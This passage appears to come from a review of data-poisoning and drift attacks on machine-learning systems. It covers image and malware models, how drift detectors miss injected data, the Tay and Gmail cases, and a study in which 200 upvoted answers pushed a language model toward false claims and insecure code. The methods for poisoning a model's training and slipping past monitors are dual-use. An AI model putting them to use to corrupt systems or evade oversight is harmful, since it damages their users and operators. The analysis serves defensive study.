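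The attacker alternates between training a model and adjusting the training images, which keep their labels and change by at most about 1% of the pixel range. This requires the whole training set but not the victim's model. On Tiny ImageNet, one network's accuracy stayed at 72%, but it took smaller changes to fool it. With DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, the smallest change that worked fell from 0.28% to 0.09% of the image's size.

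The attack was much less stealthy on CIFAR-10. The table shows how one network's results varied with the share of poisoned images. The last three columns give the average size of the smallest successful alteration under three attacks, as a percentage of the image's size. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input in a single step.

| Poisoned share | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
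|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 1.86 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 88% | 2.53 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 40% | 87% | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 86% | 1.06 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

With 20% poison, two of the three attacks needed slightly or considerably larger alterations than before, so there was no clear loss of robustness. At 40%, all three needed smaller ones, although accuracy had dropped by only two points. Gaussian noise also reduced the fully poisoned model's accuracy more, from 75% to 45%, compared with a fall from 89% to 80% for the clean model. Operators could therefore get some warning by testing on noisy copies of trusted images, which takes less computation than an adversarial attack.

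He and colleagues report that adversarial training did not fully protect the network. Its FGSM figure was 0.71 afterwards, compared with 1.86 for a clean model that had ordinary training. A fairer comparison would be with a model adversarially trained on clean data. A defence that directly reduces curvature raised the figure from 0.58 to 1.72.

### How the 2020 result stands now

Later work supports the main lesson of the 2020 study, that training for robustness does not protect a model from poison designed with that training in mind. In *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data by giving random labels to images with a trigger pattern. Certified robustness then fell sharply on images with the trigger but hardly changed on others. If a system sends every uncertified answer to a person, such an attacker could overload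 the staff at a chosen moment.

In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add noise to every training image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This tends to erase an attacker's small alterations. For one strong attack on CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch, a moderate amount of noise reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 3%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 92.3% to 71.9%. Starting from a pre-trained model raised accuracy to 79.0% and cut the success rate to zero.

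None of the seven attacks in these tests tried to shrink a certified radius. The method might still work against the 2020 attack, whose alterations to CIFAR-10 were about half as large as those in the tests. But the poisoned share would be 10%, rather than the 1% or less in the tests, and the attacker might adapt to the denoising. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) notes that certified defences against poisoning have mostly used simple methods, such as training on random subsets or flipping labels at random. It proposes a framework for a wider range of attacks.

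All these image experiments poisoned the data for a single training run. They show that poisoning can cause a persistent drop in robustness on clean test images, but they did not follow a model through several retrainings or measure how quickly clean data would repair it.

### Thirteen years of Android malware

Robustness can also change over time without anyone poisoning the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) measured this for Android malware detectors, using apps from 2008 to 2020. The dataset, KronoDroid, has about 78,000 apps run on real devices and 64,000 run on emulators (software imitations of a phone). The researchers sorted the apps by the year of their last update.

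They used two kinds of features. The static ones record whether an app declares each of 166 permissions and intents, which are requests for actions by other software. The dynamic ones count 288 kinds of system call, an app's requests to the operating system while it runs. Seven types of classifier, from random forests to recurrent neural networks, went through three protocols:

- Same-year: the model trains on part of one year's apps and classifies the rest. This is the baseline.
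- Cross-year: the model trains on one year and classifies apps from later years without any updates.
- Expanding-window: the model retrains on all years so far and classifies apps from later years.

Both attacks, FGSM and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), altered only test inputs. The researchers used logistic regression as a substitute model to generate the altered inputs, then tested them on the seven classifiers. FGSM used the substitute's gradient, while SPSA estimated the best direction in which to change the features by altering many of them at random and comparing the results. After each attack, the researchers rounded the features to valid values, because an app either declares a permission or doesn't, and the number of system calls it makes must be a whole number.

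They linked drift to vulnerability with three measures:

RobustDrop = robust accuracy in the same year − robust accuracy in the later year

ΔASR = attack success rate in the later year − attack success rate in the same year

Adversarial Amplification Factor (AAF) = attack success rate in the later year/attack success rate in the same year

A tiny constant in the last formula prevents division by zero, but the ratio is still unreliable when the same-year success rate is close to zero.

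The rounding removed nearly all of SPSA's changes to static features and many of its changes to dynamic ones, and the attack's reported success rate was zero in every cross-year setting. Robust accuracy under SPSA still declined over the years, but this must come from ordinary mistakes on newer apps, since the attack flipped practically no correct answers. FGSM still changed about four or five features per app, and the researchers base their main conclusions on its results, which are shown in the table.

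| Features and source | Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success | RobustDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, emulator | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% | 18.0 points |
| Dynamic, emulator | All years so far | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% | 22.7 points |
| Dynamic, real devices | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% | 16.9 points |
| Dynamic, real devices | All years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% | 18.7 points |
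| Static, emulator | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 10.5 points |
| Static, emulator | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% | 3.6 points |
| Static, real devices | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% | 9.6 points |
| Static, real devices | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% | 1.4 points |

Without retraining, robust accuracy fell further as the gap between training and testing grew. The rank correlation between the gap and RobustDrop ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that a longer gap always brought a larger drop.

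However, RobustDrop combines the loss of clean accuracy with any loss of resistance to the attack. If clean accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and robust accuracy from 90% to 75%, RobustDrop is 15 points, although the attack lowers accuracy by five points both times. The results for the dynamic features are similar. Without retraining, FGSM succeeded on only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, so most of the drop of 17 or 18 points must be a loss of clean accuracy.

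For static features, the median amplification factor without retraining was 1.0 on both emulators and real devices, so attacks were typically no more successful in later years than in the same year. In some settings, mainly those with static features and early training years, robust accuracy did fall faster than clean accuracy. The researchers suggest that newer apps may lie closer to the old decision boundary, but did not test this explanation. The study is therefore good evidence that old detectors make more mistakes, but weaker evidence that they become easier to fool.

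According to the abstract, retraining on all past data reduces the loss of robustness. For static features, this was true of robust accuracy, but the attack success rate rose. For dynamic features, retraining came with lower clean accuracy, lower robust accuracy and a higher attack success rate. The model may have learned outdated patterns from old apps.

Two further controls tested the effects of the amount and age of the training data. One used a smaller sample from all past years, and the other used only the latest three years. With static features from real devices, robust accuracy was 64.2% for the first and 53.0% for the second, so the choice of training history alone made a difference of 11 points.

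Comparisons between the protocols need some caution. On emulators, the size-matched models trained on an average of 3,668 apps, compared with 2,220 for the single-year models they were meant to match, so the rows may not cover the same runs. The columns are not fully consistent either. In any one run, an attack cannot lower accuracy by more than its success rate, but the first static row shows a fall of 31 points with a success rate of 22%. The figures may be medians or cover different runs.

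Even so, the study gives a rough idea of how large a change can occur without any poisoning. A ten-point drop in a similar detector's robust accuracy over a few years would not be evidence of a drift attack. A comparison with a clean copy of the detector would have to cover attack success rates as well as robust accuracy. The study used fixed yearly updates, but operators who use a drift detector to trigger retraining also have to consider attacks on the drift detector.

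### Differences between images and malware

The image results depend on the attacker's freedom to change every pixel slightly. An app permission is either present or absent, so adding or removing one moves the input by a distance of 1. A certified radius of 0.9, typical of the unpoisoned MNIST models with the least noise, would not guarantee protection against even one changed permission. The largest average radius in the 2020 study, about 1.57, would cover two changes, which move the input by about 1.41. Gaussian noise also turns yes-or-no features into values that no real app could have, so designers of malware detectors would need another kind of noise and another formula for the radius.

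Poisoning is harder to disguise in malware data than in images because an app either declares a permission or does not. An attacker cannot strengthen a weak clue of this kind by 3%, and has to submit apps that declare the permission. In both kinds of data, training examples can move a decision boundary closer to clean inputs without crossing them, but the injection fractions measured on images do not apply to malware.

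In the Android experiments, the researchers altered lists of features, not apps, and some of the altered lists may not correspond to any app that can be installed and still do harm. Attacks on dynamic features had low success rates partly because the researchers allowed each system-call count to change by at most one. Malware authors can often add thousands of harmless system calls, so a real attack on those features might succeed far more often.

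## Experiments on whether drift detectors notice injected data

Many operators use a drift detector to decide when to retrain a model. Some detectors compare the model's predictions with the correct labels as they arrive, and others compare new data with old. Both kinds miss some injected data. When they raise an alarm, operators usually retrain, and the new model may be trained on the injected data.

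### Detectors that count errors

An error-rate detector checks each of the model's answers against its label and keeps a running error rate p. For n independent examples, the standard deviation of this rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The detector gives a warning when the rate rises well above its earlier level and an alarm when it rises further. Suppose a model has been wrong on 5% of 1,000 examples, which gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the operator sets the warning at two standard deviations and the alarm at three, they come at error rates of about 6.4% and 7.1%. (These settings are illustrative.)

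According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020), the system usually starts storing recent examples in a buffer at the warning and trains a new classifier on them in the background. At the alarm, it replaces the old classifier with the new one. A variant called the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the distance between consecutive errors instead of the error rate, so it reacts faster to gradual changes but is less sensitive to sudden ones.

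These detectors miss any change that causes no recorded errors. In the attack on the centroid detector, every injected point already looks normal. If the point is also labelled "normal", the prediction counts as correct even though the point moves the boundary. Wrong labels can also hide errors. If a fraudster gets a stolen-card payment recorded as honest and the model also classifies it as honest, the drift detector counts a correct prediction. Once a model has learned from poisoned labels, its predictions match them more often, so its recorded error rate can fall while its real error rate rises.

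### Detectors that compare two windows

A two-window detector compares a reference window of older data with a current window of recent data. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm. It then moves the current window forward and repeats the comparison. The reference window can stay fixed, grow as data arrive, or slide forward behind the current one. Many of these detectors compare only inputs, so they need no labels but cannot detect an attack that changes only labels.

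Small injection fractions are also hard to detect this way. A common measure in finance is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of reference and current data that fall in bin i. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. Suppose ordinary payments are spread evenly over ten bins and an attacker supplies 5% of all payments, all in one bin. The index is then only 0.02. The attacker would have to supply about 19% of the payments to reach 0.2. (This calculation is not from the paper.)

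A detector with a sliding reference window can miss slow changes because the reference window moves along with the current one. If each window holds 1,000 connections and 10% of them are long, chance alone typically makes the two shares differ by about 1.3 percentage points. An attacker who raised the share by half a point per window would seldom cause an alarm, but after 20 windows the share would have doubled. A fixed reference would reveal the change, but it would also keep raising alarms about natural drift that the model has already adapted to.

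Collecting more data reduces the effect of chance, but Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove that common window schemes miss some drifting streams even with unlimited data. The detector compares the average composition of one window with that of another, and a stream can change while these averages stay equal in every pair of windows compared. Similarly, two months can have the same average temperature although the weather changed within each of them. A better measure of distance doesn't help, because the averages are equal.

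Whether a change can escape detection in this way depends on the windows. With a growing reference window, only changes within the initial reference period can. If an operator runs several detectors with different windows, a change has to balance out in all of them to go unnoticed. Detectors that look for any change inside a single window, instead of comparing two averages, do not have this weakness. Hinder and colleagues tested 25 combinations of stream and window scheme, with 500 runs of each, and the results matched the theory in 24 of the 25. They also used the blind spot in a water network, where they chose windows that hid the normal rhythm of demand but still revealed a leak.

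The proof warns against relying on a detector just because it raises no alarm, but it does not show that outsiders can easily produce such streams. Hinder and colleagues note that the streams may be numerically unstable, and an attacker who supplies a small share of the data cannot control how ordinary traffic disturbs the balance. They did not retrain a model on the undetected data, so the experiments do not show how much damage that data could do.

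### Adapting to an alarm or ignoring it

A model that doesn't adapt to a real change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs will keep making mistakes, but if an attacker caused the drift, adapting trains the model on the attacker's data. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* points out that most drift-handling methods treat drift as a benign change that an update will fix.

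Retraining on only a buffer of recent examples can be especially risky, because it leaves out the older clean data that would dilute the poison. If 250 of the latest 1,000 examples were injected, they make up 25% of the training data when an alarm makes the system retrain on only those 1,000, but 0.25% when it retrains on an archive of 100,000.

The operator can ask analysts to check the buffer first, but this takes time and money. When the operator can afford only a few labels, the system usually requests them for the examples that look most informative. Korycki and Krawczyk note that injected examples look informative because they seem to come from a new pattern. Even if the analysts recognise the attack, they have used part of their budget on it. Detectors that monitor only inputs add to the expense because they also raise alarms about changes that do not affect the model's accuracy.

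Retraining may not restore accuracy. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* describes attackers who learn enough about the training data to imitate legitimate examples almost perfectly. The legitimate and malicious classes then overlap, and no classifier can separate them with the existing features. The operator has to find new features, which takes much longer than retraining.

### Single poisoned examples and false concepts

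Korycki and Krawczyk divide attacks on learners that adapt to drift into two types:

| | Single poisoned examples | False concept |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker injects | Separate examples with wrong labels or altered features | A group of examples that together form a coherent pattern |
| Knowledge of the real data | Can be limited | Extensive |
| Outlier filters | May catch the examples at low rates | Will miss them |
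| False alarms | Not expected | Expected |
| Adaptation to genuine drift | Too slow or exaggerated | Misdirected or cancelled |

A false concept causes a false alarm and an unnecessary update when the data are stable, and it can contradict the genuine new data when drift is already under way. For example, if thieves start using stolen cards on travel sites, an attacker could inject similar payments labelled as honest, so that the model is trained on conflicting labels for the same kind of payment.

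Korycki and Krawczyk also built a detector meant to resist both types. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the data and uses it to reconstruct each new example. The detector signals drift if recent batches become harder to reconstruct in a way that the earlier trend does not predict. As safeguards, it limits the influence of extreme examples on training, and it models noise explicitly and switches off inputs that appear to be corrupted.

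They compared it with five standard detectors on six artificial and six real data streams, each with about 1 million to 9.6 million examples. Each detector triggered the replacement of the same type of decision tree. One attack gave random wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the examples. The other inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. The table gives the range of robustness scores over the 12 streams. In the tests with few labels, the learner received labels for 5% to 30% of the data.

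| Attack | Labels | Five standard detectors | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single examples | All | 0.40–0.87 | 0.69–0.95 |
| False concepts | All | 0.17–0.74 | 0.60–0.90 |
| Single examples | Few | 0.28–0.77 | 0.60–0.88 |
| False concepts | Few | 0.07–0.60 | 0.48–0.81 |

The robust detector had the highest score on every stream under both attacks. With many false concepts, all five standard detectors left the classifier less accurate than random guessing. The paper's formula defines the scores as the share of performance lost, which would make the robust detector the worst, but according to the text, higher scores are better. The accuracy graphs are consistent with the text, so the scores probably represent the share of performance kept.

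The false concepts did more damage than the wrong labels with much less data. One hundred concepts of 250 examples each make 25,000 examples, about 2.5% of the shortest streams and 0.3% of the longest, while the wrong labels affected up to 25% of each stream.

The two safeguards, limiting extreme examples and modelling noise, worked best against different attacks. Against false concepts on one artificial stream, the score rose from 0.38 with neither safeguard to 0.44 with limits on extreme examples, 0.65 with noise modelling and 0.72 with both. Limiting extreme examples was more effective than modelling noise against single injected examples.

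These results are good evidence that standard detectors handle false concepts poorly, but weaker evidence that the robust detector can tell an attack from genuine drift. Korycki and Krawczyk based their measures on the classifier's accuracy, not on how many alarms were correct, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat the robust detector. They also assume that genuine drift becomes more common as a stream goes on, while attacks come at intervals and make up a small share of the data. This assumption could fail if an attacker kept injecting the same pattern, or if a genuine change affected only a few customers.

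### Malware that must pass two checks

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a system that uses drift detection as a second line of defence. A neural network classifies files as malware or benign, and a drift detector ranks them by how unusual they are. Analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files and block any malware among them. To succeed, an attacker must get a file classified as benign and keep it out of the top 500.

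The researchers tested two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent, on Windows and Android files. CADE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file's features to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the features from it. For each class, CADE calculates

anomaly score = |d − m|/(bm),

where d is the distance of the compressed file from the class's centre, m is the median distance of the training files in that class, and b is a constant. A file counts as unusual if even its lowest score for any class is high.

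Transcendent multiplies two numbers, credibility and confidence, and a lower product means more drift. Credibility is the share of training files in the predicted class that fit the class no better than the new file. Confidence is one minus the highest such share for any other class. If these shares are 0.6 and 0.1, the product is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54. In these experiments, a file fits a class better the further it lies on that class's side of a decision boundary.

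The attacker knew 10% of the training data, built substitute models from it, and could increase a file's features but not reduce them. Larger changes fooled the classifier more often. On the Windows data, the success rate rose from 77.7% with changes of up to a quarter of a feature's range to 100% with changes of up to three-quarters. But when the malware also had to get past CADE, increasing changes that were already large could reduce the success rate. The altered files had combinations of features unlike anything in the training data, so the autoencoder placed them far from the centre of the benign class.

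Transcendent treats a file far on the benign side of the boundary as typical, even if the file is also far from most benign files. Large changes designed to fool a classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE.

In the poisoning experiments, the operator retrained the classifier and the drift detector on the most unusual files found so far. The attacker submitted harmless files that contained a trigger pattern, and the drift detector helped select them for training. Analysts correctly labelled these files benign, so checking the labels could not keep them out. The attacker later added the same trigger to malware.

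Adding more poisoned files raised the attack's success rate against the classifier or made little difference, but it could lower the success rate against the classifier and drift detector together. For one attack on the Windows data, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised success against the classifier alone from 87.1% to 91.3%. With the same increase, the average distance between the attacker's malware and the benign centre in a small autoencoder rose from 1.15 to 2.33. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to tell the poisoned files apart to reconstruct them, and there is little room near the benign centre, so it learns to put files with the trigger elsewhere, where they look unusual.

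Operators shouldn't treat this as a defence. In a larger autoencoder, the average distance for the same attack on the Windows data fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, and an attacker who knows about the effect can send less poison. The experiment also assumed that every file added at retraining came from the attacker. In a real batch, files from other people would compete for the same space, and the study did not measure the effects of this.

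### Alarms and poisoned device traffic

Nwokoye and colleagues examined whether drift alarms coincide with the injected data. They ran three drift detectors on the outputs of their five online learners and focused on EDDM because it raised the most alarms. The table shows EDDM's alarms for the learners without adversarial training.

| Learner | No poison, label test | 40% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | No poison, noise test | 40% noisy | All noisy |
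|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Streaming random patches | 2 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 0 |

The number of alarms did not track the amount of poisoned data, and it varied even without an attack. Streaming random patches raised two alarms in one unpoisoned run and 13 in the other. At the 40% rate, leveraging bagging was the only method that behaved as an operator would want, with no alarms on clean data and 15 or 24 on poisoned data. But it raised none when every example was noisy.

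Many of the alarms probably had nothing to do with learning. In the table, EDDM raised 13 alarms whenever a learner's accuracy and precision matched those of a model that always predicts the more common class, and ten whenever they matched those of a model that always predicts the rarer class. Such a model's mistakes depend only on the order in which the two classes appear in the stream, so EDDM was most likely reacting to clusters of one class.

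No alarm coincided with a flipped label. Under noise injection, Nwokoye and colleagues report that one alarm coincided with a poisoned example in each of six settings. Those settings had 32 alarms in total, 24 of them with leveraging bagging at 40% noise.

This overlap is lower than chance would produce. If 40% of the examples are poisoned, about ten of 24 randomly timed alarms should fall on a poisoned example. When all training labels were flipped, every training example was poisoned, yet none of the alarms matched one. The alarms and the poisoned examples therefore seem to come from different parts of the data, perhaps because EDDM was monitoring answers to test examples, though the study does not explain the mismatch. An alarm may also come well after the examples that caused it, because the model has to learn from them before its errors change. The low overlap is weak evidence that EDDM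 fails to react to poison, but the irregular alarm counts support the study's warning that an alarm is not proof of poisoning.

### Late labels in fraud detection

Error-rate detectors work only as fast as labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* gives typical delays of days or weeks for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims. Banks also check new models before deploying them, so six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

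Poisoned examples can enter retraining during this time. Suppose a bank retrains every seven days, treats undisputed payments as honest, and learns the true status of a payment after 60 days. A fraudulent payment could then take part in eight retrainings as an honest one before anyone can correct it. The bank could wait 60 days before using any payment, but its newest training data would then be two months old, and the model would miss recent kinds of fraud. (The figures are illustrative. The paper describes the risk of poisoned retraining but does not test it.)

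It does test what an operator can detect without labels, using 590,540 online payments from 182 days. A simple fraud model trained on the first 30 days, and three monitors tracked its scores, its uncertainty and the input features over the next five periods. The researcher then made three kinds of change:

| Change | Periods in which the monitors responded |
|---|---|
| Noise added to three features | 5 of 5 |
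| Noise added and labels changed | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud relabelled as honest, features untouched | 0 of 5 |

In the last test, relabelling reduced the recorded fraud rate in the final period from 3.4% to 0.2%. The monitors' combined score was 0.294 both before and after relabelling. It had to stay the same, because the monitors never used the labels and nothing else had changed. A bank that relied on these monitors would therefore receive no warning before it retrained on the false labels.

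Labels that arrive early help only partly. Some customers report fraud within days, and a bank can use these cases to estimate how many reports will follow, but the estimate assumes that early reports are representative and that reporting habits stay the same. The bank will never receive reports of payments that only the fraudsters could dispute.

### Alarms and intent

A drift detector raises an alarm when errors or data change by more than a threshold. A holiday, a software update or a run of examples from one class can trigger an alarm as easily as an attacker can. Natural drift can be abrupt and attackers can change the data slowly, so the size and suddenness of a change aren't enough to identify its cause.

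How much an alarm should raise an operator's suspicion depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers inject data in 1% of weeks, and the detector raises an alarm in 60% of those weeks and in 20% of all others. The chance that an alarm indicates an attack is then

(0.01 × 0.6)/(0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 2.9%.

A week without an alarm still has a 0.5% chance of containing an attack, only half the original figure. (These rates are invented, since none of the studies measured how often attacks on deployed systems occur.)

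Evidence of intent has to come from outside the detector. An attack is much more likely if most of the unusual payments come from a few newly opened accounts, or if independent checks show that the payments' labels are consistently wrong in one direction. But consistently wrong labels can have an innocent cause, such as a faulty labelling tool, so the operator also needs to know who supplied the data and who gained from the change.

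## Evidence from deployed systems and the people who run them

In an experiment, researchers can compare an attacked model with a clean copy. Public accounts of attacks on deployed systems seldom include such a comparison, so it is harder to tell what the injected data did. The strongest field evidence would be a confirmed injection with a measured effect on the model, while a confirmed attempt without a measured effect is weaker. Cases where ordinary feedback made a model worse show that data from users can change a system, but not that anyone has attacked one this way.

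NIST (2025) lists three real poisoning cases, involving the malware-checking service VirusTotal, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Google's Gmail. None includes a measurement of the model before and after the attack. People saw outputs change on VirusTotal and with Tay, but the accounts don't establish how much of the change came from learning. For Gmail, only the attempts are public.

### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

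VirusTotal lets anyone submit a file, checks it with many security companies' products and shares it with those companies. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the case records of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, someone had submitted many samples of this family within a short time. All the samples had the same compile time and equivalent text strings, and shared between 74% and 98% of their code. The researchers found that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn an original file into many variants.

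*added VirusTotal case-study* reports that several security companies started to classify the variants as part of the ransomware family, although most of the variants would not run. This early version of the record, which credits Christiaan Beek and his team at McAfee, concludes that the variants poisoned the data from which detection models learn to recognise the family.

The new labels are the closest thing to a measured effect in the three cases, but they don't prove that a model learned anything. An unchanged detector could flag a file that shares most of its code with real ransomware, and analysts could have added a rule by hand. Showing that a model learned would require running the detectors from before and after the flood on the same files, ideally including harmless programs and working copies of the ransomware. The records don't describe such a test.

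They also do not establish who was responsible or why. NIST describes the aim as getting the ransomware family misclassified, but a flood of broken variants could serve other purposes, such as wasting analysts' time. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also has an entry on the case, but it credits the same McAfee team. The records therefore rest on one investigation and do not confirm one another.

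### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours Tay was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

According to the ATLAS record, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, Tay used its conversations as training data, and coordinated users skewed that data by repeatedly sending Tay offensive messages. They did this partly by using a "repeat after me" function. NIST likewise describes Tay as a system that updated in real time.

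However, a chatbot can repeat a sentence without learning anything, so if most of Tay's offensive tweets were echoes, the damage was transient. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay began by parroting offensive messages and ended up generating its own, which would fit a persistent shift. But a model can also pick up the tone of the current conversation without any change to its parameters. The decisive evidence would be offensive replies to people who had sent Tay nothing offensive, and a count of how the frequency of those replies rose during the day.

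Microsoft confirmed that Tay was attacked but did not explain how the attack worked. A spokesperson told eWeek that users had made a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". The company's apology mentioned a "specific vulnerability" without identifying it (The Next Web, 2016). The apology also mentioned filters and stress tests with a small group of users, so Tay had passed some tests before its release. The accounts do not show how many hostile messages Tay received, what share of its tweets repeated users' words, or how a copy would have behaved if restarted without that day's data.

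### False reports to Gmail

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes attacks that he and his colleagues at Google observed, including those on Gmail. The most common form of data poisoning they saw was model skewing. For example, some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

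The spammers here injected false labels by misreporting ordinary spam, which still counts as poisoning under MITRE's *Poison Training Data*. NIST instead describes attackers who sent millions of emails to the filter, at about the same time as Tay, in 2016. This may have been a separate campaign, or NIST may be loosely describing the same practice. Both accounts are evidence that people tried to poison Gmail's filter, but neither establishes that more spam got through as a result.

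Google probably knows more than it has published. Bursztein advises operators to compare each newly trained classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, which would show how much a batch of false reports had changed the filter, but his article gives no results. Even if the spammers succeeded in shifting a classifier, the effect on users might have been small, because Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, and the spammers would have had to get past all of them.

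Bursztein also describes attacks on ratings. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to push down the ranking of CNN's app in Apple's and Google's app stores. Criminals on black-market forums discussed how to use Google's feedback systems against a competitor. He advises developers to assume that people will abuse any feedback mechanism. This is a rule of thumb from a practitioner who saw the attempts, rather than a measured rate of abuse.

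### What 200 ratings did to a language model

Many companies that offer language models ask users to rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and periodically train the model on these ratings. This process, called preference tuning, makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Users can only rate what the model has written, and one person's ratings are a tiny part of the total, so an attacker might seem to have little influence.

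Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether an ordinary user could change what a model tells everyone else. Their attacker can write prompts and rate the answers, but cannot write the answers or edit the training data. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes that answer.

The researchers trained Zephyr, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. They then ran two tests without any of the attacker's instructions. In one, the model had to choose between a correct answer and a false or unsafe one, and in the other it answered an open question. Because training had changed the model's parameters, everyone who used the new version would have received the altered answers.

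| What the attacker promoted | Chosen from two answers | Given to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The high figures for the animal and the financial news come from a format that few users would see. When the model could answer freely, it reverted to what it had learned before the attack, even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave false answers 16% of the time in a preliminary test. When the researchers instead put false answers directly into the training set, again as 10% of the data, the model repeated them in 93% of its open answers.

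The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in open answers after only 200 poisoned examples. The code did not check that a website's security certificate was valid, a step real programmers sometimes skip. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards a behaviour it already has is easier than teaching it a new claim that contradicts what it has learned. If they are right, operators should worry more about attacks that change which of two familiar methods a model uses than about attacks that insert invented facts.

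Adding ordinary feedback gave little protection. In the two-choice test on financial news, 100 poisoned examples still produced a rate of 73% when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Ordinary data counteract the attack on the centroid detector with finite memory, but in this case the researchers hypothesize that most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and hardly affect the false answer, while the attacker's ratings all push the same way. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same.

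Hillel and colleagues argue that the weakness does not depend on the training method, but their evidence is thin. The results above come from a method that uses single ratings. When they switched to one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they reported 11% for the two-choice test on the invented animal and 5% for open questions. They call the effects comparable, although the first method gave 51% to 65% in the two-choice test.

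### How close this is to a commercial system

The experiment reproduced the user's side of a commercial service more closely than the company's side. The researchers tested whether models would produce the false answers on request. Zephyr did so in 68% of attempts, so an attacker would need about 300 attempts to obtain 200 false answers. GPT-5, a much stronger commercial model, did so in 43% of 150 attempts, but the researchers could not train it on the ratings of those answers. They also built the training set themselves, and no company had a chance to filter it. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test.

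*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the service to the public in July 2024 and kept training the model on conversations with users.

| | *LLM Hypnosis* | Meta's characters |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion |
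| Use of user ratings | Train the model directly | Help select examples for training |
| Main source of preferences | Ratings, 10% of them from the attacker | Trained annotators |
| Very similar prompts | Stay in the data | Sampling removes many of them |
| Test on real users before full release | None | A/B test, usually one week |

Several of these differences would make the attack harder. Meta removes prompts that are close in meaning to others, so it would probably remove most of a batch of 200 variations on one question before training. It also limits each character to 3% of the sampled conversations, but one person can talk to many characters. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, which would address this more directly, though an attacker could get around that limit by opening more accounts.

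In an A/B test, a company gives the new model to some users and the old one to others, and compares how the two groups behave. Meta typically assigned 10% of its traffic to each group and measured engagement, meaning how often and how much people used the service. This controlled comparison would detect only damage that changes how much people chat. A model that recommended slightly less secure code, or gave a wrong answer about one company's shares, would hardly affect engagement.

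The Meta report gives no sign that anyone attacked the system, and other companies may rely on ratings more heavily or filter them less. The report does show a commercial reason to train on recent data. Meta trained one copy of a model on prompts from the latest version's users and another on prompts from earlier versions, and the copy trained on recent prompts did 10.6% better on depth of engagement. A company that waits several weeks to vet its data gives up some of this gain.

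### Harm from ratings without an attacker

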